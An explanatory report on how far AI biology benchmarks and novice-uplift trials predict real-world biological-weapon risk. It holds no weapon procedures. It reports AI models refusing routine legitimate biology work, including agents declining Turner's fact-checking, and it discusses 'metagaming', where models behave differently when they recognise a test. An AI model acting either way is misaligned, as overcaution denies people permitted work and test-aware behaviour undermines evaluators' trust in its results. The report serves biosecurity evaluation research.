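# Why AI benchmark scores may not predict success at causing real-world harm

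## What the scores measure and what real harm would require

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer difficult questions about biology and chemistry. Some of those answers could help someone make a weapon, so developers and outside evaluators test new models for dangerous knowledge before release. They mainly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let them compare models with each other and with people. The best models now score higher than trained specialists on many biology benchmarks.

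Beating the experts does not by itself show that the model could help someone do serious harm. A benchmark score measures how well the model answers questions, but to cause harm with a biological or chemical weapon, somebody has to physically produce and use it. Whether the score predicts success at those tasks is an empirical question, and much of the evidence is less than two years old.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

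In April 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, presented the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). They wanted to know whether models could give practical help with laboratory work as well as textbook facts. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* includes a description of a typical question from Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who worked on the test. A researcher has been growing a certain virus in a certain type of cell, under stated conditions and for a stated time, and the model must identify the most likely reason that something has gone wrong. The team aimed for questions that a web search would not answer, and some require the model to interpret an image.

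Virologists with doctorates also took the test, each answering questions in their declared areas of expertise. Their average score, 22.1%, is the test's expert baseline. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Compared individually, 94% of the virologists did worse than o3.

Models' scores have continued to rise since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026 scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline that SecureBio now puts at 21.6%. The model did equally well on a revised version of the test that makes shortcuts harder. SecureBio tested the model with its filters for biological content switched off and excluded refused questions from the score, so the 61% reflects what the model can answer rather than what a member of the public would get from it.

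Working virologists got nearly four in five of these questions wrong, yet they can still do virology. They have colleagues to ask, experiments to repeat, and skills that the test doesn't cover. A model that scores 61% is therefore much better than virologists at a very hard written exam, but that doesn't make it three times as good at virology. Even on the exam, it still misses about four in ten of the questions it attempts.

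### Why a high score settles less than a low one

Before 2025, biology benchmarks served a simpler purpose. According to a post from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, companies could cite models scoring below experts as one reason to rule out risk. The reasoning was sound but limited. If a would-be attacker lacks specialist knowledge that the project requires, a model that knows less than the specialist cannot fill the gap, whatever else is true of the attacker. The argument needs only one further assumption, that the testers did a decent job of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, tools and practice. This matters because a badly prompted model can score low and still know a great deal.

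Model scores then passed those of experts. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, ten times each. Over that period, the best score on the text-only part of the VCT more than quadrupled. Several models also matched or passed experts on other tests, including one on cloning, the routine laboratory work of assembling pieces of DNA.

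If some harm requires expert knowledge, a model without that knowledge cannot supply it. That argument stopped applying once models had the knowledge, but it does not follow that they can supply everything else the harm requires. Active Site, a research nonprofit that tests AI assistance in working laboratories, compares the situation to learning to drive, where memorising the manual does not necessarily predict how someone will do behind the wheel. A learner who fails the written test probably should not be on the road, but passing it does not show that they can drive.

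In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence that the models could do this.

High scores are still some evidence, though. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer show what new models can do that older ones could not. But a set of harder tasks still separates models, and recent gains are mostly on these tasks, which researchers think bear on real risks. This suggests that models are gaining knowledge that would matter for real harm, but the scores don't measure how much of that knowledge a person would get from using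 them.

### From a right answer to a finished project

The reason to worry about knowledge in particular is historical. Donoughe told Chow that a fair number of people have tried to make biological weapons, and that a major reason they failed was that they lacked the right expertise. If so, a cheap and always available source of expertise removes a safeguard. Researchers look for *uplift*, which is how much better people do with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone.

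Uplift is what a person gains from using a model, but benchmarks normally test the model without a user. A user first has to ask a question that gets the answer they need. Benchmark questions come from experts, who know the technical terms and which details to include. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, object that people nonetheless read the scores as predictions of how useful a model will be to a novice, meaning a study participant with little or no training in the field tested. A novice whose cells are dying may not know to mention the cell type or the age of the culture, and so may never ask the question that the model would have answered correctly.

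Wrong advice is a separate problem, because a novice may follow it for a week when a specialist would often notice and discard it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined novices' conversations with mid-2025 models during laboratory work and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This obstacle should shrink as models improve, and the same analysis found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

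After that, somebody would have to do the work in a wet lab, a laboratory where people physically handle biological or chemical materials. Much of what matters there is hard to put into words. Benchmarks test models *in silico*, meaning on a computer, without physical experiments.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, including hand skills, practised judgement and the shared habits of a team. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins describes coming to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, which he thought was more like learning a language than collecting separate facts. He distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge.

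People who have *relational* tacit knowledge could write it down, at least a piece at a time, but seldom do, either because they are keeping it secret or because they don't realise that a newcomer needs to be told. *Somatic* tacit knowledge lies in the body. A cyclist, for example, can balance without being able to explain how. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can do much of the baking but can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. He thinks that people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but that nobody can at present foresee how to spell out the third.

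People confuse the three kinds of tacit knowledge because they usually occur together and feel the same to a learner. This confusion matters when interpreting the VCT. SecureBio calls it a tacit knowledge benchmark, and Donoughe says its questions cover things that experienced colleagues pass on by word of mouth, which fairly describes relational tacit knowledge. But a question with an answer key can test only what its writers managed to write down. A model's high score is good evidence that laboratories' unwritten advice is now available outside them. It is almost no evidence that the user can keep a culture sterile, and no evidence that a group of people can work together.

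Sociologists of weapons programmes stress teamwork. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, draw on histories of the American, Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes to argue that each stage, from research to large-scale production and testing, needed different people in different teams to cooperate. Reading the published science did not provide that cooperation. They think policy discussions focus too much on access to materials and papers, and too little on how people and institutions get things done.

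Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree in a more recent essay, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that "tacit knowledge" has become an umbrella term for any laboratory know-how, and that biosecurity professionals rely on it too heavily. They hold that the simplest forms of misuse would need only foundational laboratory skills, so a person's inexperience is a weak safeguard.

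I̶t is possible to accept a good deal of both positions, because they concern different actors.

How reassuring the need for tacit knowledge is depends on the threat model, which is an explicit account of who might cause a harm, the broad stages involved, and what stands in the way. A state that wants an arsenal needs an organisation, but one person with a smaller aim might not, and people can learn hand skills with practice.

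### Every step, and the means and the will

Even a capable user has to reach the end. Researchers speak of end-to-end success, completing every step of a project, as opposed to doing well on separate steps. The arithmetic is unforgiving. Let p₁ be the chance of getting through the first stage, p₂ the chance of getting through the second after succeeding at the first, and so on. Then the chance of finishing is

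P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

With five stages and an 80% chance at each, P is about 33%. Now leave four stages at 80% and let the fifth, which might have nothing to do with knowledge, stand at 5%. P falls to about 2%, and no amount of help with the other four can lift it above 5%. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

But by the same formula, if AI raises the chance of success at one stage from 20% to 80%, P quadruples, however small it was. Even if the absolute chance of success remains low, the relative increase might matter more when enough people are trying.

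Some stages depend on access to resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experts who argue that getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain serious challenges for novices. Benchmarks do not test the first two, and neither do most experiments with people. Hong and colleagues, for example, gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and caution that the results cannot show whether a novice could set one up. Causing harm also requires the intent to do so, which most people with access to a chatbot do not have and no test of a model can measure.

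An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as code, search or laboratory robots. It may take over work the user would otherwise have to do to cause harm, so a benchmark that tests a single model on single questions could understate what a person with several tools can do.

### Why most of the evidence comes from biology

The difference between a good answer and a physical result is easiest to see in biology. AI companies and governments have named biological misuse among the most important emerging risks, and researchers have responded by studying it. Evaluators have paid less attention to chemical weapons. Cyberattacks get plenty of attention, but they take place on computers, where a test task can closely resemble a real attack.

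Researchers in this field can also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A study of people actually trying to make a weapon could break national law or international treaties, and publishing it could cause harm. So researchers set tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria, and infer from the results how people would do at the dangerous tasks. That inference adds uncertainty, and some of the relevant data, especially on states, is classified.

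In a 2026 computer-based trial, novices with AI models answered biology questions far more accurately than novices with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial Active Site ran in mid-2025, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

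## What biology benchmarks test and what they leave out

Designers of school exams and hiring tests have long worried about candidates who do well on the test but badly afterwards. They distinguish two properties of a test, and both apply to AI benchmarks.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam made up of long word problems has poor construct validity if good mathematicians fail it because they read slowly. *Predictive validity* is the extent to which a test's scores predict an outcome outside the test, such as whether the students who did best in a medical school's entrance exam become better doctors. A test can have construct validity without predictive validity. The entrance exam might measure knowledge of chemistry accurately but fail to predict which students will be good with patients.

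To establish construct validity, researchers compare scores with other evidence about the same ability. Specialists should do better than beginners, and nobody should be able to score well through a shortcut, such as noticing that the longest option is usually correct. GPT-6.2 Astra did as well on the shortcut-resistant version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test as on the original, which is some evidence that its score doesn't depend on shortcuts.

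Predictive validity takes much more work to establish, because researchers need outcomes as well as scores. Suppose they had several models. For each model i they would record its benchmark score, Sᵢ, and then run a laboratory trial to find its uplift:

Uᵢ = (success rate with model i) − (success rate with the internet alone)

The benchmark would have predictive validity if models with higher scores (S) also produced more uplift (U). Measuring U takes a separate trial for each model, so the data accumulate slowly. Active Site's trial from mid-2025 found a U of −1.4 percentage points, but one result is not enough to tell whether U rises with S. The trial also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for the outcome people worry about.

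A chemistry benchmark called AISLE, short for AI Scientists' Last Exam, allows a rough comparison between simulated and real laboratory work. Its organisers connected seven models to automated equipment in two laboratories and had them search for recipes, such as how to mix a solution of a given colour. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on this task in simulation and 16.46 on the real instruments. Such a drop would matter less for prediction if the models kept the same ranking, but skill at one physical task did not reliably carry over to another. The Gemini model that did best at finding recipes never got back on target in the three runs where its equipment had drifted without warning, although three runs is a very small sample.

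Because outcome data are so scarce, benchmark designers mostly aim for the easier goal of making tests resemble real work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends assessments with high *ecological validity*, meaning that test conditions are like those of real life. A test that resembles laboratory work is more likely to predict success in the laboratory, but only outcome data can show whether it does.

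### What a benchmark question supplies

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialists wrote 125 of the questions in a large benchmark of ordinary biology research tasks. For each question, a specialist took a protocol, the written instructions for a laboratory procedure, and added an error that would clearly ruin the experiment, such as a changed incubation temperature. The model reads about the disappointing result and has to find an error that would explain it. Each question ends with an instruction to name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes.

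A student whose real experiment has failed does not know whether the instructions are at fault. The sample might be contaminated, or the student might have made a mistake at a step that the instructions describe correctly. There may be more than one fault, or the experiment may have been done correctly and the hypothesis was false. The benchmark question has none of this uncertainty, because somebody planted an error in the text and the task is to find it.

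The question also contains the relevant facts, in a specialist's words, while the student has only what they happened to notice and write down.

If the model suggests four possible causes, the student has to decide which to try first without an answer key, and each attempt may take days. The benchmark's designers removed that decision so that they would have one answer to grade. This is sensible for a test, but the decision is a large part of troubleshooting.

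OpenAI has made a similar complaint about narrow questions. Its *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), which presents another biology benchmark, describes researchers' work as reconciling conflicting results and deciding what to do next while still uncertain. Even in written tests, understanding a procedure seems to be easier than working with it. *BioProBench*, a benchmark that draws on 27,000 human-written protocols, reports that ten models generally understood protocols well but did significantly worse on other tasks.

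### LAB-Bench and LABBench2

LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, came out in 2024 and was one of the first benchmarks to cover practical research skills such as reading the literature and troubleshooting protocols. According to Laurent and colleagues, its designers used multiple-choice questions and included any relevant DNA sequence or figure in the prompt, to simplify grading and accommodate the models of the time. Models have since come close to the maximum score, or passed human scores, on several parts.

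LABBench2 covers many of the same skills as LAB-Bench in 1,912 tasks. Most require the model to write its own answer, and many require it to find the right paper, file or database entry first. Every model did worse on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench in every group of tasks the two share, with accuracy lower by 26% to 46% depending on the model.

Some of that drop would appear even if the two benchmarks tested exactly the same knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%. Without the options it scores 50%, though it knows just as much. (LAB-Bench's real figures will differ.)

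Much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from looking things up. Laurent and colleagues asked models questions about figures and tables under three conditions: with the image alone, with the whole paper, and with neither, so that the model had to find the paper itself. Scores fell from each condition to the next. Models were very good at reading a figure they were given and much worse at finding it.

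The harder benchmark may underestimate how well the model would perform for a biologist, who can recover much of the lost performance by giving the model the right paper. A novice, however, may not know which paper to look for.

The part of LABBench2 that comes closest to planning an experiment has only 14 tasks. In each, the model must design a complete procedure for joining pieces of DNA, and a program checks whether the design would work. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark simplifies real research, which includes physical laboratory work, unclear goals and many rounds of work over days or weeks.

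### Tests built from laboratory records

In 2026, several companies tried another way of making tests realistic. They took the tasks from things that had happened in laboratories.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Benchling, a software platform where scientists document their experiments. Scientists often start from a published protocol and change it to suit their work. The team compared the published and changed versions and turned the differences into 149 tasks from 96 protocols. At least two reviewers with doctorates and laboratory experience checked each task. A model reads the protocol and a scientist's question about it, may search the web, and writes one answer.

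Another model then grades the answer against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. Each item j earns a mark sⱼ of 0, 1 or 2 and has a weight wⱼ for its importance, so that

score = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ 2wⱼ

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the nine models, at 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These figures are shares of the available credit, not percentages of tasks answered correctly. An answer could earn most of the credit and still leave out something the experiment needs to work.

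In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal describes typical errors. Models treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, or assumed they could read a result directly from a measurement without considering calibration. Some missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. Singhal notes that such answers sound sensible on paper.

OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, published on 6 November 2026, has 100 routine tasks and concentrates on raw data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that researchers choose which charts and images to publish in scientific papers, so benchmarks that use them may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. In BioBasicsBench, models instead have to interpret data such as photographs of gels, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings, and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

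DeepTech reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, up from 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its mistakes were very basic. In one counting task, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as others, so its total was about 12% too high. In another task, it correctly saw two patterns of bands on a gel but mixed up what they meant and picked the wrong colony. OpenAI cautions that the higher score does not show that a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory.

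The third of these tests, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), is from the company Gamow Labs and is easily confused with the first benchmark because their names are similar. It tests whether an AI agent can decide what to do next, using 20 decisions from records of drug discovery and genomics research. The agent gets the records that existed at the time, without the laboratory's own interpretation or decision, and has to make a decision itself. Graders use 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, based on what the laboratory decided.

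GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%. The uncertainty is large because there were only 20 tasks, each run once. The 95% interval for Astra is 34% to 48%. Across the five agents that Gamow tested, the pass rate was 47% on criteria about identifying something and 21% on criteria about choosing, committing or ranking. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

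| Benchmark | Described by | Size | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LABBench2 | Laurent and colleagues | 1,912 tasks | Share of correct answers | 26% to 46% below LAB-Bench |
| BenchBench-Protocol | Sivakumar and colleagues | 149 tasks | Weighted rubric with partial credit | Best model 59.2% |
| BioBasicsBench | OpenAI | 100 tasks | Share of available points | Best OpenAI model 66.7% |
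| LabBench | Reilly and colleagues | 20 tasks | 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria per task | Best agent 40.8% |

### Why the scores are lower

These results don't show scores falling steadily as tests get closer to laboratory work. GPT-6 Astra took three of the tests in this report and scored highest on BioBasicsBench, which covers routine laboratory data, at 66.7%. It scored about 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert baseline, and 40.8% on LabBench.

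Without an expert baseline, it is hard to say whether 41% or 59% is low. Sivakumar and colleagues had reviewers confirm that the BenchBench-Protocol questions were answerable, but they did not have human experts take the test. Gamow had biologists verify every LabBench task, but that does not show how a biologist from another laboratory would have scored. Working virologists averaged about 22% on the virology exam, so specialists might do worse on these tests than one would expect.

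Low scores on these benchmarks partly reflect the designers' decision to make them hard. Sivakumar and colleagues selected difficult tasks and warn that models may do better on the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed easily.

Scores also depend on how a task is graded. In one LabBench task, a compound that kills cells also set off a strong early signal inside them, and the records didn't show whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to test this but ranked it second. GPT-6 Astra passed 4 of the 20 criteria on its first attempt. It passed 15 when given an added sentence advising it to rank first the experiment that could distinguish cause from correlation, so much of the score evidently depended on that one choice.

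Disagreement among experts is harder to rule out. The answer keys for BenchBench-Protocol and LabBench come from what particular scientists did, and another competent scientist might have done something else. Sivakumar and colleagues note that the reagents and instruments at hand constrain real changes to protocols, and a model may have no way of knowing what the laboratory had. Reviewers can remove an answer key that is wrong, but a model may still lose marks for a good answer that is missing from the key. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark made from requests that users sent to a scientific AI agent, describes both itself and BenchBench-Protocol as giving up a clean answer key to stay close to real work. One way to measure the problem would be to give the same decisions to several independent specialists who have not seen the original laboratory's choice, and count how often they agree.

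There is still good reason to think that the models lack some ability. They struggled with much the same thing on BenchBench-Protocol and LabBench, which have different makers, materials and scoring, and that is better evidence of a weakness than either score alone. In Benchling's test they did comparatively well at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion, and worse when they needed a feel for which approach an expert would consider best. In Gamow's they could describe the evidence but usually could not choose.

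Gamow also investigated the nature of this weakness. For five central decisions that every agent had got wrong, the team added one sentence directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer. The model then made all five decisions correctly. Reilly and colleagues conclude that it had the biological knowledge but failed to use it unprompted. That seems right for these five cases, although the team ran each only once, and in one of them the overall score rose only from 35% to 40%. The experiment does not settle whether the laboratory's choices were the only defensible ones, because the people who wrote the hints knew which choices the model was supposed to make.

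A specialist working with the model might supply such a hint without thinking of it as help, while a novice would not know to. The same model could therefore be a strong assistant to a trained biologist but a much weaker one to a beginner.

### What evaluators measured in GPT-6.2

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a document that describes the model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates biology tests that assess two levels of concern, High and Critical, from tests that are only informational. Some of the newer tests are meant to go beyond questions with known answers, and Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

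For a test called Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. The model reads a description of an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results support the hypothesis. It cannot have memorised unpublished results, so Bio-Probe avoids a common weakness of benchmarks. But 21 results is a small sample, and predicting an experiment's outcome is a different skill from carrying out the experiment. In another test, EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent new computational methods for prediction tasks in biology, and OpenAI grades the methods' accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI describes both tests as exploratory.

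The company also reports a simulated laboratory evaluation, but says it does not yet have a threshold for what result would indicate worrying uplift. Without evidence of predictive validity, meaning data that connect scores to real-world outcomes, evaluators cannot tell which scores should cause concern.

SecureBio independently tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, using knowledge benchmarks, tests of AI agents, a refusal benchmark, and questioning by its own virologists. The model scored far above the expert baselines on the knowledge benchmarks. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it improved by about three points on the Virology Capabilities Test and modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on a test of molecular biology and another of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed, with no distinct step up in biological capability, although anyone following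 only the virology score would have seen steady progress.

SecureBio cautions that these scores, which leave out refusals, do not describe the help available to the public. SecureBio also had only 18 days between getting access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A laboratory trial with novices would hardly fit into that time, which helps explain why evaluators keep using benchmarks they know are incomplete.

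The difficulty is common to the whole field. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviewed several hundred papers on the subject. His review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), examines what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It covers benchmarks, uplift trials, studies of safeguards and developers' safety policies, and treats the connection between scores and risk as something researchers have yet to establish.

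Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a compatible conclusion in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a narrower survey of eight AI developers. Publicly described benchmarks were the most common kind of evaluation. All of them, including those whose designers had tried hard to capture practical laboratory skills, had saturated quickly, meaning that models soon scored near the top. Epoch AI thinks the benchmarks miss so many real-world complications that it is hard to be certain what saturation means for risk. Saturation also limits prediction statistically, because if every new model scores about the same, differences in score cannot predict other differences between models.

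### How scores can understate ability

Benchmark scores can also underestimate how much a model could help someone cause harm. For safety purposes, this may be worse than an overestimate, because a developer might release a dangerous model because of a low score.

The simplest reason two evaluators can report different scores for the same model is that they treat refusals differently. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions and gets 60% of the others right. An evaluator who leaves out refusals will report 60%, and one who counts them as failures will report 42%. SecureBio uses the first method for its knowledge benchmarks. Sivakumar and colleagues use the second, giving refusals and badly formatted answers a score of zero.

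Refusal rates vary enough for this to matter. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on 61 routine, legitimate biology tasks and found refusal rates from 7% to 74%. While writing the review, Turner set a group of Claude agents to check its facts and statistics, but nearly every model Turner tried refused parts of the work because of the subject, so Turner finished the checking by hand.

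Safeguards can also change between versions of a single model. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's external biology filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of the requests in one of SecureBio's hazardous tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. If refusals were counted as failures, the updated version would score zero on that test, and a reader might think that OpenAI had removed the model's ability to answer. Counting refusals as failures better reflects what an ordinary user gets, while leaving them out better indicates what the model could provide if its safeguards failed.

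Weak prompting is another cause. Gamow's hints show how much difference one sentence can make, and BenchBench-Protocol gives the model a single turn, so it can't ask the scientist a clarifying question. Repeated attempts also help. Sivakumar and colleagues had each model attempt every task ten times, and Claude Opus 5 rose from 59% to about 75% when they counted only its best attempts. They call this an upper bound because the grader used the rubric to pick the best answer. A person in the lab would have to recognise it without the rubric.

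Missing tools lower scores too. In Laurent and colleagues' tests, web search made models considerably better at finding papers, patents and clinical trials, and tools (probably the ability to run code) made them much better at working with DNA sequences. A test without those tools would have underestimated what the same model could do for someone with an ordinary subscription. GPT-5.2 Pro also got artificially low scores on tasks that supplied sequences as files, because OpenAI's programming interface did not accept the right file types for that model. Specialised databases remained difficult for every model, even with tools.

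Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses what the company calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how an evaluator will grade or reward it. OpenAI raises this as a caution about its alignment tests, which examine a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. Metagaming could also distort a knowledge benchmark. If a model takes a question for a test of dangerous knowledge, it might withhold an answer that it would give to someone it took for a working scientist, or it might try harder than usual and raise its score. Evaluators can check for this by giving a model the same problem twice, once as an exam question and once as part of ordinary laboratory work.

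## Trials in which people answer questions with and without AI

Benchmarks test AI models without human users. The cheapest way to include users is to give people the benchmark questions, let some of them use AI, and compare the two groups' results. This requires no laboratory and no handling of pathogens.

In a trial like this, everyone works on the same tasks. The treatment group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use the internet but not AI. The control group matters because so much biology is already online that a novice who gets the right answer from a chatbot might have found it with a search engine anyway. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should be alike in other ways on average, and the difference between their scores is an estimate of uplift.

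Some researchers also test the models alone on the same questions, and compare all the results with experts' scores. They can then see how close people using a model come to the model's own score, and whether novices with a model do as well as experts.

### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that made all of these comparisons. The team, mainly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, recruited 57 novices in two cohorts.

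Ten of the 57 participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology or film, answered written questions over two months. Each person alternated between using AI for one task and not using it for the next, so that the comparison did not depend on which group had more capable people. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long task and was randomly assigned to do it with or without AI.

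The 206 written questions came from six benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Participants could spend between an hour and a half and six hours on each question, depending on the benchmark. The other two sets consisted of longer coding and design tasks, and one of them allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4, and could compare their answers.

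AI helped a great deal. The paper's headline is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. This number is an odds ratio, though, which is not quite what the phrase suggests. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the odds are p / (1 − p), and

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

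where p₁ is the chance with AI and p₀ the chance without it. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio, which simply divides one success rate by the other, is about 3.5. That is still a large effect. It also means that by this measure novices with AI got more than four in five answers wrong.

| Test | Novices with AI | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
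| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | Novices without AI 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | Novices without AI 10.4%, experts 31.0%, average model alone 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, model alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Model alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Average model alone 10.7%, best model alone 21.1% |
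| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | Novices without AI 58.2% |

Four of the benchmarks had an expert baseline, and novices with AI beat it on three of them. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the same kinds of question. The trial shows that a novice with AI and plenty of time can answer better than a specialist who has neither, but it doesn't show how much better a specialist with both would do.

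Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task, was the only test where AI made no clear difference. Participants with and without AI all received the published paper that the task relied on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left participants to read the right literature rather than search for it, and that AI would have helped most with the search. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tests may come from finding and sorting information. However, the result is weak evidence, because only 15 people did the task and the instructions accidentally left out a section that graders would have used for three of the ten marks in its last part.

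### Why models often did better without the novices

On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone outscored the novices using models. The novices could have scored higher by pasting in each question and copying out the answer.

Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly. The user keeps a share k of those correct answers, and manages to fix a share f of the wrong ones. Then

user's accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × f

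The user beats the model only by fixing more answers than they spoil. If the model gets 45% right, and a novice keeps 60% of its right answers and fixes 5% of its wrong ones, the novice ends up with about 30%. (These numbers are invented, but they land close to the virology scores.)

Most participants asked for direct answers at some point, but 83% also wrote about checking what the models told them, and about half said they were unsure which of several models to believe. Checking is a good habit for someone who knows the field, but a novice who can't tell a sound objection from a poor one may end up rejecting a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

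This is a failure of elicitation. The uplift figure describes particular people using particular models in mid-2025. Because people get better with practice, uplift could rise even if the models don't improve. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model could contribute should look at the model-alone score as well as the trial.

On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, novices beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. That could be true, since a user is less likely to spoil a correct answer when the model is usually wrong. But the participants also had the web and a research tool that searches it, while the models alone answered from a single prompt. A few participants found questions from this benchmark posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on it early. The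 novices' score of 27.8% was five correct answers out of 18, and with two fewer they would have scored below the best model.

### How far to trust the numbers

All the results on written questions, and therefore all the comparisons with experts, come from the same ten people. They answered enough questions to show that AI helped them, but it is less certain that another ten people would gain as much, particularly as some participants had experience of testing or prompting AI models, which most novices lack.

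The team also could not keep participants from knowing whether they had AI, since there is no placebo for a chatbot. People who believe they are at a disadvantage may give up sooner, which would exaggerate the uplift. Participants in the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to persist with a hard question. They also had little reason to cheat by secretly using AI, which would have hidden some of the uplift. Neither giving up nor cheating seems likely to account for a fivefold difference on the virology test.

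The paper reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. This figure is the share whose notes contained no complaints about safety filters, according to an AI annotator, so it is not a test of whether the filters work. Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems, and anyone whom one model refused could try another. When the team gave Long-Form Virology directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts.

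A more basic limit is that the tasks are themselves benchmark questions. If nobody knows how well scores on a benchmark predict laboratory success, the same is true of uplift on that benchmark. The trial does show, as a benchmark alone cannot, that a person with no training can get much of the model's knowledge from it, although that person did not have to formulate the question.

### OpenAI's earlier trial and the argument over its statistics

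Two years earlier, a trial with a similar design had produced a much less clear result. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat, and graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. Each task concerned a different biological agent so that the answers would not combine into a plan.

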